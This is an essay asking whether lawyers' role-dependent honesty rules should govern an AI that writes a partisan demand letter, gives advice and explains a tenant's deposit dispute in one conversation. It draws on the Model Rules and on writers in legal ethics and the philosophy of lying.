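# Honesty rules for an AI that argues a side, gives advice and explains disputes in one conversation

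## What lawyers owe to courts, clients and disputing parties, and three requests to an AI

Lawyers in the United States work under written honesty rules that depend on the job they are doing. A lawyer arguing a case in court may present one side. When advising the client in private, the same lawyer must give a frank opinion of the case, including its weak points. A lawyer who helps two parties settle a dispute takes neither side. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT now do versions of all three jobs, often for people who have no lawyer, and it is an open question which of these rules, if any, should apply to them.

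People already use chatbots this way. The British legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK in December 2025 and January 2026. As JUSTICE reports in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven shared their conversations. They asked about their rights, had the chatbot write complaint letters from scratch, and asked it to put legal language into plain words. One query in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) begins "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit". Participants chose which conversations to share, so the mix of requests is only a rough guide to what people ask.

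### The Model Rules and the three roles

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national professional body for lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template. Each state adopts its own version, and lawyers can lose their licence for breaking that version. The versions are often close. For instance, the main provisions on honesty toward courts in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* match those in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* almost word for word. Numbered comments follow each rule, and some of the best-known lines about lawyers' honesty come from them. According to the preamble to Minnesota's rules, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *A Lawyer's Responsibilities*, the comments guide interpretation but add no duties, and only the text of the rule has authority.

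Three of the functions that the preamble says a lawyer may perform matter here. An advocate makes the best case for one side. An advisor tells the person asking what the advisor really thinks they should know or do. A neutral explainer sets out a dispute without taking or serving a side. (This last definition is a little wider than the lawyers' own category, since a legal neutral normally also tries to help the parties reach a resolution.) Candor means saying what is true and also volunteering what the listener needs in order not to be misled.

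### What an advocate owes a court

Rule 3.3 governs a lawyer's statements to a tribunal, meaning a court or other body that decides a dispute after hearing the parties. Paragraph (a) forbids a lawyer to make statements of fact or law, or offer evidence, that the lawyer knows to be false. It also requires the lawyer to correct any earlier false statement that matters to the case. Finally, a lawyer must tell the court about any adverse authority they know of, which is law such as a statute or precedent that counts against their own side. This duty applies when the opposing lawyer has not mentioned the law, and the law controls in the jurisdiction and directly opposes the client's position.

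The rule bars only evidence the lawyer "knows" is false, so a lawyer who has good reason to suspect that evidence is false may still present it. Under the comments, however, a lawyer cannot ignore an obvious falsehood, and others may infer knowledge from the circumstances. They say that a lawyer who discovers the falsehood only after presenting the evidence should first urge the client, in private, to withdraw or correct it. If the client refuses, and withdrawing from the case is impossible or would not undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court what it needs to know, even if that means revealing something the client said in confidence.

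Within those limits the advocate can be thoroughly partisan. Under Comment 4, the lawyer need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law", but must acknowledge the authorities that bear on the case. Under Comment 2, the lawyer need not vouch for the evidence. This is not simply a licence to mislead, because the documents in a lawsuit ordinarily carry the client's assertions, and readers in a court understand them that way (Comment 3). But when a lawyer asserts something on personal knowledge, as in a sworn statement, the lawyer must know that it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

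*Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*, in the *ABA Journal*, traces the duty to a 1935 opinion in which an ABA committee derived it from a general call for "candor and fairness" in the 1908 Canons of Ethics. In 1949 the committee reaffirmed the duty and defined it broadly, to cover any overlooked decision that the court should clearly consider. The ABA's later Model Code, in a paragraph reproduced in the University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, gives the reason: law is complicated, judges depend on the lawyers in front of them to find it, and a judge who has all of it will decide better. After disclosing the unwelcome precedent, the lawyer is free to argue that it is wrong.

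Such rules are hard to enforce because a regulator has to prove what the lawyer knew, as Susan Saab Fortney, a legal ethics scholar, told the *ABA Journal*. Some of the published cases therefore involve knowledge that was hard to deny. In a 2001 Alaska case, the defence lawyer had failed to cite a leading decision in which he had been the lawyer of record.

### Adverse law and adverse facts

Lawyers have no matching general duty to disclose adverse evidence, meaning facts that count against their side. In *Disclosure to court of opposing party's potential affirmative defense* (2012), the Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA) considered a lawyer whose client had signed a written agreement that might have given the person he was suing a defence. The lawyer believed in good faith that the agreement was unenforceable, and the opponent had no lawyer. ISBA concluded that the lawyer did not have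 to mention the agreement to the court, partly because of that good-faith belief and partly because the rule covers "legal authority" and an agreement is a fact. ISBA added that a duty to disclose facts would be onerous, since lawyers generally know of some that hurt their own clients. A false statement about the agreement would still have broken the rule.

The opinion is advisory and binds no court, but the distinction follows from the wording of Rule 3.3(a). One reason for it, given in Comment 14, is that the other side will ordinarily present the other half of the story. Fortney's remark about precedent suggests a second reason. A court that misses a controlling case may get the law wrong for people who aren't parties to the dispute, whereas a court that misses a fact usually harms only an opponent who had a chance to find it. The first reason is weaker when the opponent cannot present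 that half of the story. Under the preamble, a zealous advocate can assume justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented", but ISBA found no duty to disclose in the Illinois case even though the opponent had no lawyer.

There are two exceptions. A lawyer must disclose all material facts, good and bad, in a hearing that the other side does not attend. Under comment 3, silence can also amount to a false statement in some circumstances. Neither exception requires a lawyer to give a balanced account of the evidence in an ordinary contested case.

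### What an advisor owes a client

The first sentence of Rule 2.1, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, requires a lawyer representing a client to use independent professional judgment and give candid advice. According to the first comment, legal advice often involves "unpleasant facts and alternatives" that the client would rather not face. The lawyer may put them as gently as honesty permits, but should not leave them out because the client may be unhappy to hear them.

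In *RPC 2.1*, the lawyer and ethics columnist Mark Fucile notes that the ABA's version of the rule has stayed essentially the same since 1983 and that disciplinary cases under it are uncommon. He cites one from 1990, in which Indiana's highest court disciplined a lawyer for telling a client what the client wanted to hear while knowing it was inaccurate. Fucile stresses that the decision stays with the client. An advisor who has explained that a case will probably fail has done the job, whether or not the client goes ahead.

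Candor toward a client can also mean giving advice unasked. A lawyer generally waits for the client's question, but under comment 5 may need to speak up when a client proposes a course likely to bring substantial adverse legal consequences. Under comment 3, a lawyer can simply answer a narrow technical question from an experienced client, but may need to tell an inexperienced one that more is at stake than the technical answer. These comments matter for an AI system because its users are often new to the law.

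A lawyer is usually both advocate and advisor in the same case. *EC 7-3* of the ABA's earlier code, which the University of Houston Law Center reproduces, called the two roles "essentially different". It said that where the limits of the law are unclear, an advocate should resolve the doubt in the client's favour, while an advisor should, in appropriate circumstances, predict what the courts would decide. Under these rules, a lawyer can tell a client that a reading of a statute would probably lose and then argue for that reading without being dishonest.

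A lawyer may also serve as a neutral, such as a mediator, who helps parties resolve a dispute without representing any of them. Rule 2.4 covers this work.

### A dispute over a deposit

To illustrate the differences, suppose a tenant who paid a deposit of $1,800 moves out of a flat in Michigan. The landlord returns $600 and keeps $1,200, with an itemised list: $800 for a burned kitchen worktop and $400 for cleaning. The tenant thinks the whole deduction is unfair. In one conversation, the tenant asks an AI system for a demand letter to the landlord, then whether to sue, and then for a fair account of the dispute to show a flatmate, who has seen none of the earlier messages.

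The tenant has given the AI two facts that count against them. One of their uploaded photographs from moving day shows a burn mark on the worktop. They also mentioned mailing an objection twelve days after the landlord's list arrived, which was too late. The Michigan Legislature's *Response to notice of damages* (1972) gives a tenant seven days to reply by mail and say in detail which charges they accept and which they dispute.

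On these facts, the tenant has probably lost the $800 by missing the deadline but can probably still recover the $400. The Michigan Courts' *Specific Landlord-Tenant Laws*, a guide to the state's statutes and cases, explains that after a timely objection, a landlord who wants to keep disputed money for damage generally has to sue for it within 45 days of the tenant's departure, or can owe double the amount kept. A tenant who does not reply in time loses that protection and forfeits the damage charges that the landlord was right to make. But the tenant does not forfeit money that the landlord had no right to keep, and a Michigan appeals court held in 1983 that ordinary cleaning is not damage. The answer depends on the state. In Florida, according to the Florida Senate's *Deposit money or advance rent; duty of landlord and tenant* (2024), the tenant would have had 15 days to object. Missing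 that date would have let the landlord deduct the money, but the tenant could still have sued later to recover it.

Suppose a lawyer working under the Model Rules received the three requests.

The demand letter is advocacy, but it goes to the landlord rather than a tribunal, so Rule 4.1 applies instead of Rule 3.3. Under the comments to the Missouri Supreme Court's *Transactions with Persons Other Than Clients* (1985), a lawyer must be truthful with outsiders but generally has no duty to give an opponent relevant facts. The lawyer could press the point about cleaning, demand all $1,200 while privately expecting to accept less, and leave out the burn mark and the late reply. But the lawyer could not write that the worktop was undamaged or that the tenant had answered within the week. Half-truths are also prohibited, so a letter that enclosed every photograph except the one with the burn, and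 called them a full record of the flat's condition, would probably break the rule.

In settlement talks, lawyers must disclose some facts but may stay silent about others. The State Bar of Arizona contrasts two ABA opinions, under which a lawyer must reveal that the client has died but has no ethical duty to tell the other side that the time limit for a claim has run out. In a summary of the second opinion, the lawyer Thomas Spahn (2000) reports that the lawyer may not reveal the missed time limit, because that information is the client's confidence. Silence toward an opponent is therefore sometimes a duty the lawyer owes to the client.

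If the dispute reached a court, the tenant's lawyer would not have to volunteer the burn mark, because it is adverse evidence. But having seen the photograph, the lawyer could not call the tenant to testify that the worktop was unmarked. The seven-day rule is adverse legal authority, which lawyers have a duty to disclose. The North Carolina State Bar reads that duty as covering statutes and regulations as well as court decisions. On that reading, the tenant's lawyer would have to cite the rule if the landlord's side did not.

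There is some room for argument here. In the State Bar of New Mexico's *Advisory Opinion 1987-2* (1987), a committee agreed unanimously, but for different reasons, that a lawyer who believed a time limit for bringing a claim did not apply could keep quiet about it. Some members relied on the limit being arguable and the other side being able to waive it, and some on the lawyer not raising the issue. Others thought "legal authority" meant only court decisions, which North Carolina's reading contradicts. The tenant's lawyer has no obvious argument that the seven-day rule does not affect the worktop charge, so disclosing the rule looks safer. The lawyer would have to tell the court about the rule, but the date the tenant posted the reply is a fact, so the lawyer could leave it to the landlord to show that the tenant had broken the rule.

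The second request, whether to sue, calls for an advisor, who can drop nearly all of that reticence. Under Rule 2.1 the lawyer would tell the tenant that the photograph supports the landlord, that the late reply has probably cost $800, and that the realistic claim is for $400, to be weighed against the time and expense of a lawsuit. A careful lawyer would have said much of this before sending the letter, so that the tenant knew it was an opening position and not a forecast.

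A neutral explainer answering the third request would include the burn mark, the missed deadline and the rule about cleaning, without arranging them to help the tenant. The flatmate would learn that each side has a point and roughly how much money each point is worth.

### The question for an AI

None of these rules binds the AI in the example, and recent amendments have kept the duties on lawyers. *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, in the *Colorado Lawyer*, sets out a new section that holds lawyers accountable for violations resulting from their use of AI. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also addresses attorneys' obligations, including candor toward tribunals. When a tenant goes straight to a chatbot, there is no lawyer for such rules to bind. Lawyers'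 ethics can still serve as a model, but they rely on an opponent, a judge, and an audience that knows which job the speaker is doing. None of these is guaranteed in the tenant's conversation. The AI writes a letter that leaves out the burn mark, and a minute later the tenant asks the same AI what it honestly thinks.

The question is whether honesty rules for particular roles can work for a single AI system that moves between those roles in one conversation. One view is that they can, and that the AI should owe the landlord, the tenant and the flatmate different degrees of candor, much as a lawyer would. Another is that the AI should meet one standard in all three texts, whatever the user has asked it to write. A third is that each role should go to a separate speaker. The Model Rules already partly separate roles, since Rules 3.4(e) and 3.7 limit trial advocates' freedom to give personal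 opinions on the case or act as witnesses in it.

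## The case for letting honesty depend on the role

Writers who let honesty depend on the role think that some statements and silences are honest from an advocate but would be dishonest from an advisor, because listeners rely on the two for different things. They still limit what an advocate may say. American legal ethicists developed most of the arguments, largely to defend lawyers who speak for clients they think should lose. An adversary system needs such lawyers because, as Daniel Markovits (2003) points out in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View*, half of all legal representation is on behalf of someone who ought to lose.

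### Two advocates and an undecided judge

In *Professional Responsibility*, the 1958 report of a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall argued that partisan argument helps an impartial judge. They reasoned that anyone deciding a dispute needs an early theory of it to know which facts to look for. That theory then tends to harden into a verdict, because people "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Two committed advocates slow this down by keeping rival readings of the case alive while the details come out. A judge working alone would have to build each side's case with full conviction and then let go of it, which is very hard. Fuller and Randall called the partisan advocate "an indispensable part of a larger ordering of affairs", in a passage that Markovits (2014) quotes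 in *What Are Lawyers For?*.

This reasoning does not apply to advice. When a lawyer advises a client, no opponent supplies the other reading and no judge chooses between them, so Fuller and Randall asked the lawyer to keep enough distance from the client to assess the client's plans objectively. They also held that an advocate who obscures the dispute in order to win has done the job badly.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the related claim that partisan lawyers bring more of the facts to light. They had 104 first-year law students play lawyers in a stabbing case where the defendant pleaded self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a rising price, and chose which ones to pass to the judge. Half worked for a client and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict.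 The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

The advocates bought more facts than the neutral students only when most of what they found hurt their client. Pairs of advocates gave the judge a different mix of facts than other pairs did, but not a larger number of distinct facts.

| Who presented the case | Balance of facts found | Balance of facts presented |
|---|---|---|
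| Two neutral students | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral students | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One advocate (whose side comes first) and one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate (whose side comes first) and one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One advocate (whose side comes first) and one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two opposing advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two opposing advocates | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

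When both sides had an advocate, the weaker side gained some ground and an even case stayed even, but when only one side had an advocate, the evidence always tilted toward that side. The benefit therefore came from having an advocate on each side. Even then, helping the weaker side isn't always good. Lind and colleagues note that it corrects an error only if the facts found so far were unrepresentative. Otherwise it hides how strong the other side's case is. The students chose among facts that the experimenter supplied, so the study has no bearing on advocates who make facts up.

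When an AI argues one side on request, its reader often sees no opposing argument, which is worse than any of the arrangements in the table. Individual advocates in the study passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, but in the mixed pairs a neutral colleague was there to supply some of what they left out. Fuller and Randall's argument therefore most strongly supports letting an AI write for one side when someone else, or the AI itself on a second request, will argue the other.

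### Zeal, friendship and fidelity

In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman defends partisan lawyers as protectors of individual rights. He starts from the premise that a free society respects the dignity of every person, including one who is in the wrong. People need counsel to assert their other rights, and in Freedman's view a lawyer who helps only after deciding that the client deserves it has judged the case before the court does. He concludes that lawyers must represent their clients zealously. One of his examples is a Bulgarian treason trial in which the defence lawyer told the court that the defence had to help the prosecution find the objective truth, then ridiculed his own client's defence. The state executed the client and later found that the verdict had been wrong.

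Freedman extends the argument to civil disputes. He observes that people with power do not usually negotiate unless they face a credible threat of losing in court. In his view, a landmark ruling that tenants have a right to habitable premises is fulfilled only in the everyday cases that apply it.

One can accept that an advocate's honesty differs from an advisor's without accepting how far Freedman would let zeal go. His earlier article *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer* (1966) concerns lawyers who must either betray a client's confidences or take some part in deceiving the court. He argued that a defence lawyer may call a client to testify even when the lawyer knows the client will lie. Rule 3.3 now forbids this.

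Charles Fried, in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), compared the lawyer to a "special-purpose friend". He argued that morality lets people favour those close to them without showing that this is best for everyone. In his words, "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" (quoted in Kennedy 2025). He also argued that people cannot use their legal rights without expert help. From this he concluded that a lawyer may take on a client's interests as a friend would, and may, for example, plead that a valid debt is too old to enforce. He did not extend this to wrongs the lawyer commits in person, such as lying to someone.

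The comparison to friendship fits an AI badly because friendship is selective, and a popular chatbot may be drafting letters for a tenant and the tenant's landlord at the same time.

Markovits rejects the comparison for lawyers too, and his reason makes his own theory easier to apply to a machine. Friends bring their whole judgment to a friendship, he argues, whereas a lawyer holds judgment back so that the client's view comes through undistorted, "like a good music system". He calls this virtue fidelity. His argument for it runs as follows:

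1. People will always disagree about what is just, and about which procedures best find out.
2. A society therefore needs decisions that the losers will accept as legitimate, even when they think them mistaken.
3. People accept a decision more readily when they had a real chance to be heard. Courts, though, are remote and technical, so most people need someone to put their case in a form the court can use.
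4. Clients will trust only a translator who does not judge them first.
5. So lawyers should serve their clients' point of view and leave truth and justice to the court.

To support the third and fourth steps, Markovits cites research on felony defendants. Their opinion of the court's legitimacy seemed to depend more on how much they dealt with their lawyers, for instance how often the lawyers consulted them, than on how much they dealt with the court.

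This argument does not require the translator to like the client or believe the case, so an AI could in principle do the work. But it does require a court, because Markovits confines his claims to lawyers in litigation. Those claims cover a demand letter only as the first step in a dispute that a court might eventually decide. Many such disputes never reach a court, because the recipient pays or the correspondence stops.

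### Arguing without asserting

All of these arguments explain why an advocate may be partial. According to Markovits, critics also make a separate charge, that lawyers lie by putting forward plausible versions of the facts that they do not believe. He thinks this charge could hold even if the charge of unfairness were fully answered, because a practice might be good for everyone and still make liars of the people who carry it out. He is blunter in his later book, where he writes that lawyers "remain professionally obligated to lie and to cheat" (quoted in Zipursky 2010, *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice*).

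One reply is that a liar has to offer a statement as true. When someone asks for the best case for one side, both parties understand that the writer is not offering it as its own opinion, so the writer can argue for a conclusion it rejects without lying. The legal critics David Luban, Richard Wasserstrom and Arthur Applbaum resist defences of this kind. OpenAI has published a rule for its models on requested arguments.

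Three definitions of lying from the philosophy of language develop the first premise. Don Fallis's *What Is Lying?* (2009) defines lying as stating something you believe to be false while believing that a norm against saying what you believe to be false is in effect. Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Asserting* (2013) defines it as asserting something you believe to be false. To assert something, in his account, is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground, which is roughly what the people in a conversation accept for its purposes. Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) requires that you believe you are in a setting where saying something amounts to guaranteeing it. Actors on a stage do not lie under any of these definitions, and a debater assigned to one side has a similar defence.

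The definitions also show that a statement can be a lie even when both parties know it is false. Suppose a dean punishes only students who confess, and a student tells the dean "I did not cheat" when both know that the student did. Many philosophers call this a lie, although it deceives nobody, because the student is still putting the statement on record as true. A requested argument is excused because both parties understand that it is written to argue a side, but that understanding may cover only part of the text.

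**Invented facts.** A tenant who asks for the strongest letter understands that the AI will choose and arrange the material. The tenant does not normally understand that the AI might make up a statute, and will probably take any statute in the letter to be real. On Fallis's account, the norm against saying what is false still applies to that citation. On Stokke's, the AI has proposed adding the statute's existence to what the two of them accept. Hence the request covers the conclusion and the emphasis, and leaves the AI answerable for the factual claims. It would be different if the tenant had asked for a practice exercise with imaginary law. (An AI that invents a statute without realising it is not lying on these definitions, but the tenant is no better off.)

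The landlord has not seen the tenant's instructions, but knows what a demand letter is and who benefits from it, and so can tell, as the tenant can, that the letter is one-sided. Other genres make this less clear. If the tenant asked for a one-sided history of the dispute in the style of a newspaper report and posted it online, readers could fairly take it as an attempt at the truth. The AI might reply that the tenant made the assertion and that it was only a ghostwriter. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but the AI may still have helped the tenant to deceive others. The role view needs a further rule for that, such as the lawyer's duty not to assist a client's fraud.

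When an AI drafts a letter for a tenant to sign, "I cleaned the flat before I left" is the tenant's claim. The tenant makes it by sending the letter and is best placed to know whether it is true. An AI that doesn't know should ask or leave a blank. But if the "I" in "I have looked at the photographs and the worktop was undamaged" is the AI, readers will take the sentence as testimony from something that has examined the evidence. Having been asked for an argument does little to change this. Rule 3.4(e) places a comparable limit on lawyers at trial. An AI that argues a side has good reason to keep its own "I" out of the argument and save it for its own assessment.

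Even where the argument from assertion succeeds, it shows only that the AI did not lie, and Saul doubts that misleading someone is generally better than lying to them. A tenant who asks for a letter has agreed that the landlord will read one side, but hasn't necessarily agreed to remain ignorant of the other. A tenant who has never heard of the seven-day rule cannot have agreed to its omission. I think the role view is strongest when it allows the AI to argue the tenant's side to the landlord but still requires it to be candid with the tenant.

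### What requested argument is good for

The practical case for AI advocates starts with people who have no other advocate. Some people in JUSTICE's survey were already using chatbots to write their complaint letters. If Freedman is right about power and negotiation, a competent letter can get a reply that a confused one would not. It may also make a dispute more equal when only the landlord had professional help, and Lind and colleagues' results suggest some benefit in such cases. Landlords can use chatbots too, so the gain to tenants depends on how many tenants had no help before and how many landlords already had it.

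Markovits gives a less obvious reason for the same AI to argue and advise. Part of a lawyer's work is to talk clients out of weak claims, and he thinks clients accept this only from someone they believe is on their side. If that holds for software, a tenant might more readily accept "you will probably recover only $400" from an AI that has just written them a forceful letter than from one that refused to write it. This is a guess, and the research he cites is about human lawyers.

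People can also ask the AI to argue against their own side. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, but where no such opponents exist, he thought it essential to imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A tenant can do this in a minute by asking for the landlord's best reply. That letter would open with the burn mark and then raise the missed deadline. A balanced summary would contain both facts, but the tenant might learn more from seeing how well the landlord could use them together. The usual objection to one-sided writing mostly doesn't apply here, because the reader asked for the argument, knows which side it takes, and already has the opposite case in mind.

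### The letter to the landlord

In the deposit dispute, the role view lets the AI open the letter with the cleaning charge, where the tenant is strongest, argue that ordinary cleaning is not damage under Michigan law, and ask for the full $1,200. The AI can write "I dispute the worktop charge", because the tenant does dispute it. It can't write "I objected within seven days", because that is false, and the landlord, who received the late objection, can prove it. "Michigan law entitles me to the whole deposit" is harder to judge. A landlord will read it as a contention, but the AI has good reason to think it wrong, and the tenant may believe it. The AI can avoid the problem by writing "I ask you to return the full $1,200", which demands the same money without stating that the law requires it.

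When the AI gives the tenant the letter, it should also say what it left out and why. The tenant hasn't yet asked whether to sue, but is about to send a demand based on the AI's draft and needs the information before doing so.

The letter's one-sidedness is acceptable only for its intended reader. If the tenant forwarded it to the flatmate as "what the AI thinks happened", the flatmate would have no reason to look for a missing photograph.

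## The case for one standard of honesty in every role

The second view is that an AI should meet the same standard of honesty whether it is arguing, advising or explaining. Someone who takes this view can accept much of what Fuller, Freedman and Markovits wrote about lawyers, but would object that their defences of partisan advocacy depend on courts and so don't apply where there is no court. The philosophers who developed this argument were writing about lawyers, and they doubted that even courts could justify all the partisanship lawyers are allowed.

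### A licence that depends on an institution

In his 1975 article "Lawyers as Professionals", the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom described lawyers' conduct as role-differentiated behaviour, which means that a role can make it right to set aside moral considerations that would otherwise count heavily. Parents do this when they put their own children first, as do lawyers when they pursue any legal goal a client brings them, whatever they think of it. *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* (Wu, 2025) quotes Wasserstrom's conclusion that the lawyer's world is at best "a simplified moral world" and often an amoral one.

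Wasserstrom put the burden of proof on anyone who defends the lawyer's role, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”*. The usual defence is that the legal system works well only if everyone in it keeps to their part. Wasserstrom replied that this persuades only people who already have great confidence in the system. He accepted the defence for criminal lawyers, because prison is serious and the state has vast resources. He doubted that it covered civil work, such as drafting a will that disinherits the client's children for opposing a war.

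By that test, an advocate has little licence to be partisan in a deposit dispute, because nobody faces prison and the landlord is not the state. Someone appealing against the government's refusal of a disability benefit has a better claim to a partisan AI, and a tribunal would normally hear that appeal anyway.

Wasserstrom, as quoted in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, also thought that partiality raises a special problem for lawyers because an advocate "directly says and affirms things". A doctor can treat a patient without endorsing anything the patient has done, but a lawyer helps largely by telling other people that the client should win. A chatbot raises the same problem because its help consists almost entirely of text.

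Luban (2009), in *The adversary system excuse*, begins with a practitioner's remark that a lawyer "is a technician" with no responsibility to believe or disbelieve the client. Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, asks how much wrongdoing a lawyer can excuse by appealing to the adversary system, and answers that it depends on how good the system is. Outside criminal defence, he finds the grander claims for adversary trials unconvincing, including the claim that they are the best way to find the truth. He accepts only the pragmatic argument that the system does about as well as the alternatives and is not worth the trouble of replacing. That argument justifies keeping the system, but it is too weak to excuse a lawyer who does someone a serious wrong. An AI writing outside any legal proceeding has an even weaker excuse, because it cannot point to a system that will correct its one-sidedness.

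Wu rejects Wasserstrom's conclusion, drawing on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that ordinary morality contains several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. No duty always outranks the rest, so a person has to judge which is weightiest in each case. Wu concludes that ordinary morality still applies to lawyers in their role. This may answer the charge of amorality, but it gives little support to the role view of AI. If ordinary duties already explain why a lawyer may favour a client, they can also explain why an AI may help a tenant, and the AI needs no separate permission as an advocate. It would still have to weigh that help against the harm to anyone it misleads.

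### Whether a new name changes the act

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum once suggested that lawyers were "serial liars" because they repeatedly try to convince others of claims and arguments that they themselves think are false. Lawyers objected that he had misdescribed their work. In *Are Lawyers Liars?* (2009), Applbaum replies that the lawyers are the ones misdescribing it.

Applbaum calls their objection the argument of redescription. They argue that within the practice of law the act is advocacy, so the word "lying" no longer applies. The argument has some merit, because some acts exist only inside a practice. Nobody can checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess, for example. But Applbaum thinks that when a practice gives an act a new description, the old one usually still applies. A boxer who lands a punch has scored, but has also hit somebody, and if the punch is acceptable,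 it is because the other boxer agreed to the fight.

Applbaum's complaint is about what a speaker is trying to make others believe, so it still applies even if someone who writes an argument on request does not assert its conclusion.

Suppose it is the landlord in the deposit dispute who asks the AI for a letter that will persuade the tenant to drop the matter. The AI writes, "You did not respond within the seven days that Michigan law allows." This is true, but the letter leaves out that the tenant can probably still recover the $400 for cleaning, and a tenant who doesn't know this may give it up. That tenant would lose the money because of a false belief the letter encouraged, whether or not the letter is called advocacy.

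Defenders of the role view can rightly point out that the tenant knew whose letter it was, and so had reason to distrust the landlord's conclusions. But a reader can't work out which rule a letter leaves out just from knowing that it is partisan.

### What a court has that a chat lacks

Four features of a trial help to make partisanship tolerable: an opponent, a judge, rules of evidence and sanctions.

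The opponent probably matters most, and some AI-written texts do go to one. The landlord who receives the tenant's demand letter has seen the worktop, has the late objection on file and can write back. But when the AI advises the tenant on whether to sue, the landlord can't reply and doesn't know the conversation is taking place.

A judge has no money at stake in the case and has usually seen others like it, but Fuller and Randall worried that even a professional judge would settle on a theory too early. The tenant has $1,200 at stake and already thought the whole deduction was unfair when the conversation began.

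A court can exclude a document that nobody can authenticate, and witnesses generally have to answer the other side's questions. In a chat, the AI can put the tenant's memory of how clean the kitchen was into the letter without checking it. The closest substitutes are a link to the statute or a request for the photographs, and these help only if someone reads the statute or looks at the photographs.

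Lawyers who lie to a court risk losing their licences, a penalty that doesn't apply to an AI. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for general standards of AI truthfulness, points out that penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and that it is unclear how to apply this to an AI. Nobody can hold an AI personally liable either, as they could an employee, though its developer may still face lawsuits or lose customers. The difference between lawyers and AIs is also smaller in practice, because it is hard to prove what a lawyer knew.

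Some of these safeguards return if the tenant sues, because the landlord can then contest the letter's claims before a judge. At that point, the case for letting the AI argue one side is nearly as strong as it is for a lawyer. The AI's advice gets no such check, because the tenant acts on it before anyone else has seen it.

### Hearings without an opponent

Lawyers' rules already cover cases where the opponent is absent. In an ex parte proceeding, only one side appears before the judge. A common example is a request for a temporary restraining order, which forbids an action until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Under Rule 3.3(d), as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes prints it, the lawyer must tell the tribunal all the material facts they know that will enable it to make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

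This reverses the usual treatment of adverse evidence. Comment 14 explains that in these hearings "there is no balance of presentation by opposing advocates", yet the judge must give the absent party just consideration. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge as "wholly dependent" for the facts on the lawyer who appears. That lawyer is still an advocate and can still ask for the order, but can't keep quiet about bad facts, because the opponent is absent. Nothing else in the Model Rules supports the one-standard view so directly.

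A tenant deciding whether to sue is in a similar position to that judge. Both are about to make a decision based on one speaker's analysis, with the other side absent. The tenant may depend on the speaker even more than the judge does, since a judge knows some law.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the two duties mainly protect different people. A restraining order binds the absent party, and the lawyer's disclosures help the judge treat that party fairly. The tenant's decision to sue doesn't bind the landlord, who will get a hearing, so in the chat the tenant needs protection more than the landlord does. The AI's duty is therefore closer to an advisor's duty under Rule 2.1, though the AI would have to disclose much the same things as the lawyer seeking the order. The landlord also needs protection when the tenant can act without a hearing, for instance by posting an accusation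 online.

The missing information also differs. A judge at a one-sided hearing already knows the law and needs the facts. The tenant supplied the facts, including the photograph of the burn, but doesn't know why they matter legally. A version of Rule 3.3(d) for chatbots would therefore have to cover adverse law and what the known facts imply, as well as the facts themselves.

One limit on the lawyer's duty hardly applies to the AI. The Texas version, *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, covers only "unprivileged" facts, so a lawyer need not reveal what privilege protects, such as certain communications with the client. Confidentiality may give the AI a reason to leave the burn mark out of a letter to the landlord, but not to avoid the subject with the tenant, because the information is the tenant's own.

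### One user in three positions

In court, the client instructs the lawyer, the judge decides the case, and other people may be listening, so the lawyer can speak to each of them differently. When a tenant asks an AI to write a letter about a dispute, the tenant is also the first to read it and the one who decides what to do about the dispute. A lawyer's client would normally get the lawyer's frank opinion as well as the letter, but the AI's letter may be the only legal writing about the dispute that the tenant ever sees.

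It therefore makes sense to sort texts by who will rely on them. A demand letter, a speech for a mock trial and an opinion article are meant for other people, while the answer to "Should I sue?" is for the user. The answer to "Give me the strongest case for suing" is also for the user if they are still deciding. They have asked for an argument but will treat it as advice. An AI with one standard could make the case for suing, but it would include in the same answer anything that might change the user's decision.

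Some texts that argue a side are also read as advice. A tenant who reads a confident letter demanding $1,200 may expect to receive that amount, even though the letter was meant for the landlord. This is another reason for the AI to explain the claim's weak points separately.

The harder question is what the AI owes the landlord. Read strictly, the one-standard view would require the AI to mention the burn mark in the letter or refuse to write the letter. A tenant without a lawyer would then get a worse letter than a landlord with one. A refusal would also invite Wasserstrom's other complaint about lawyers, described in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, that they treat clients paternalistically and think they are the best judges of their clients' interests. An adult who knows what a demand letter is can reasonably want a partisan one.

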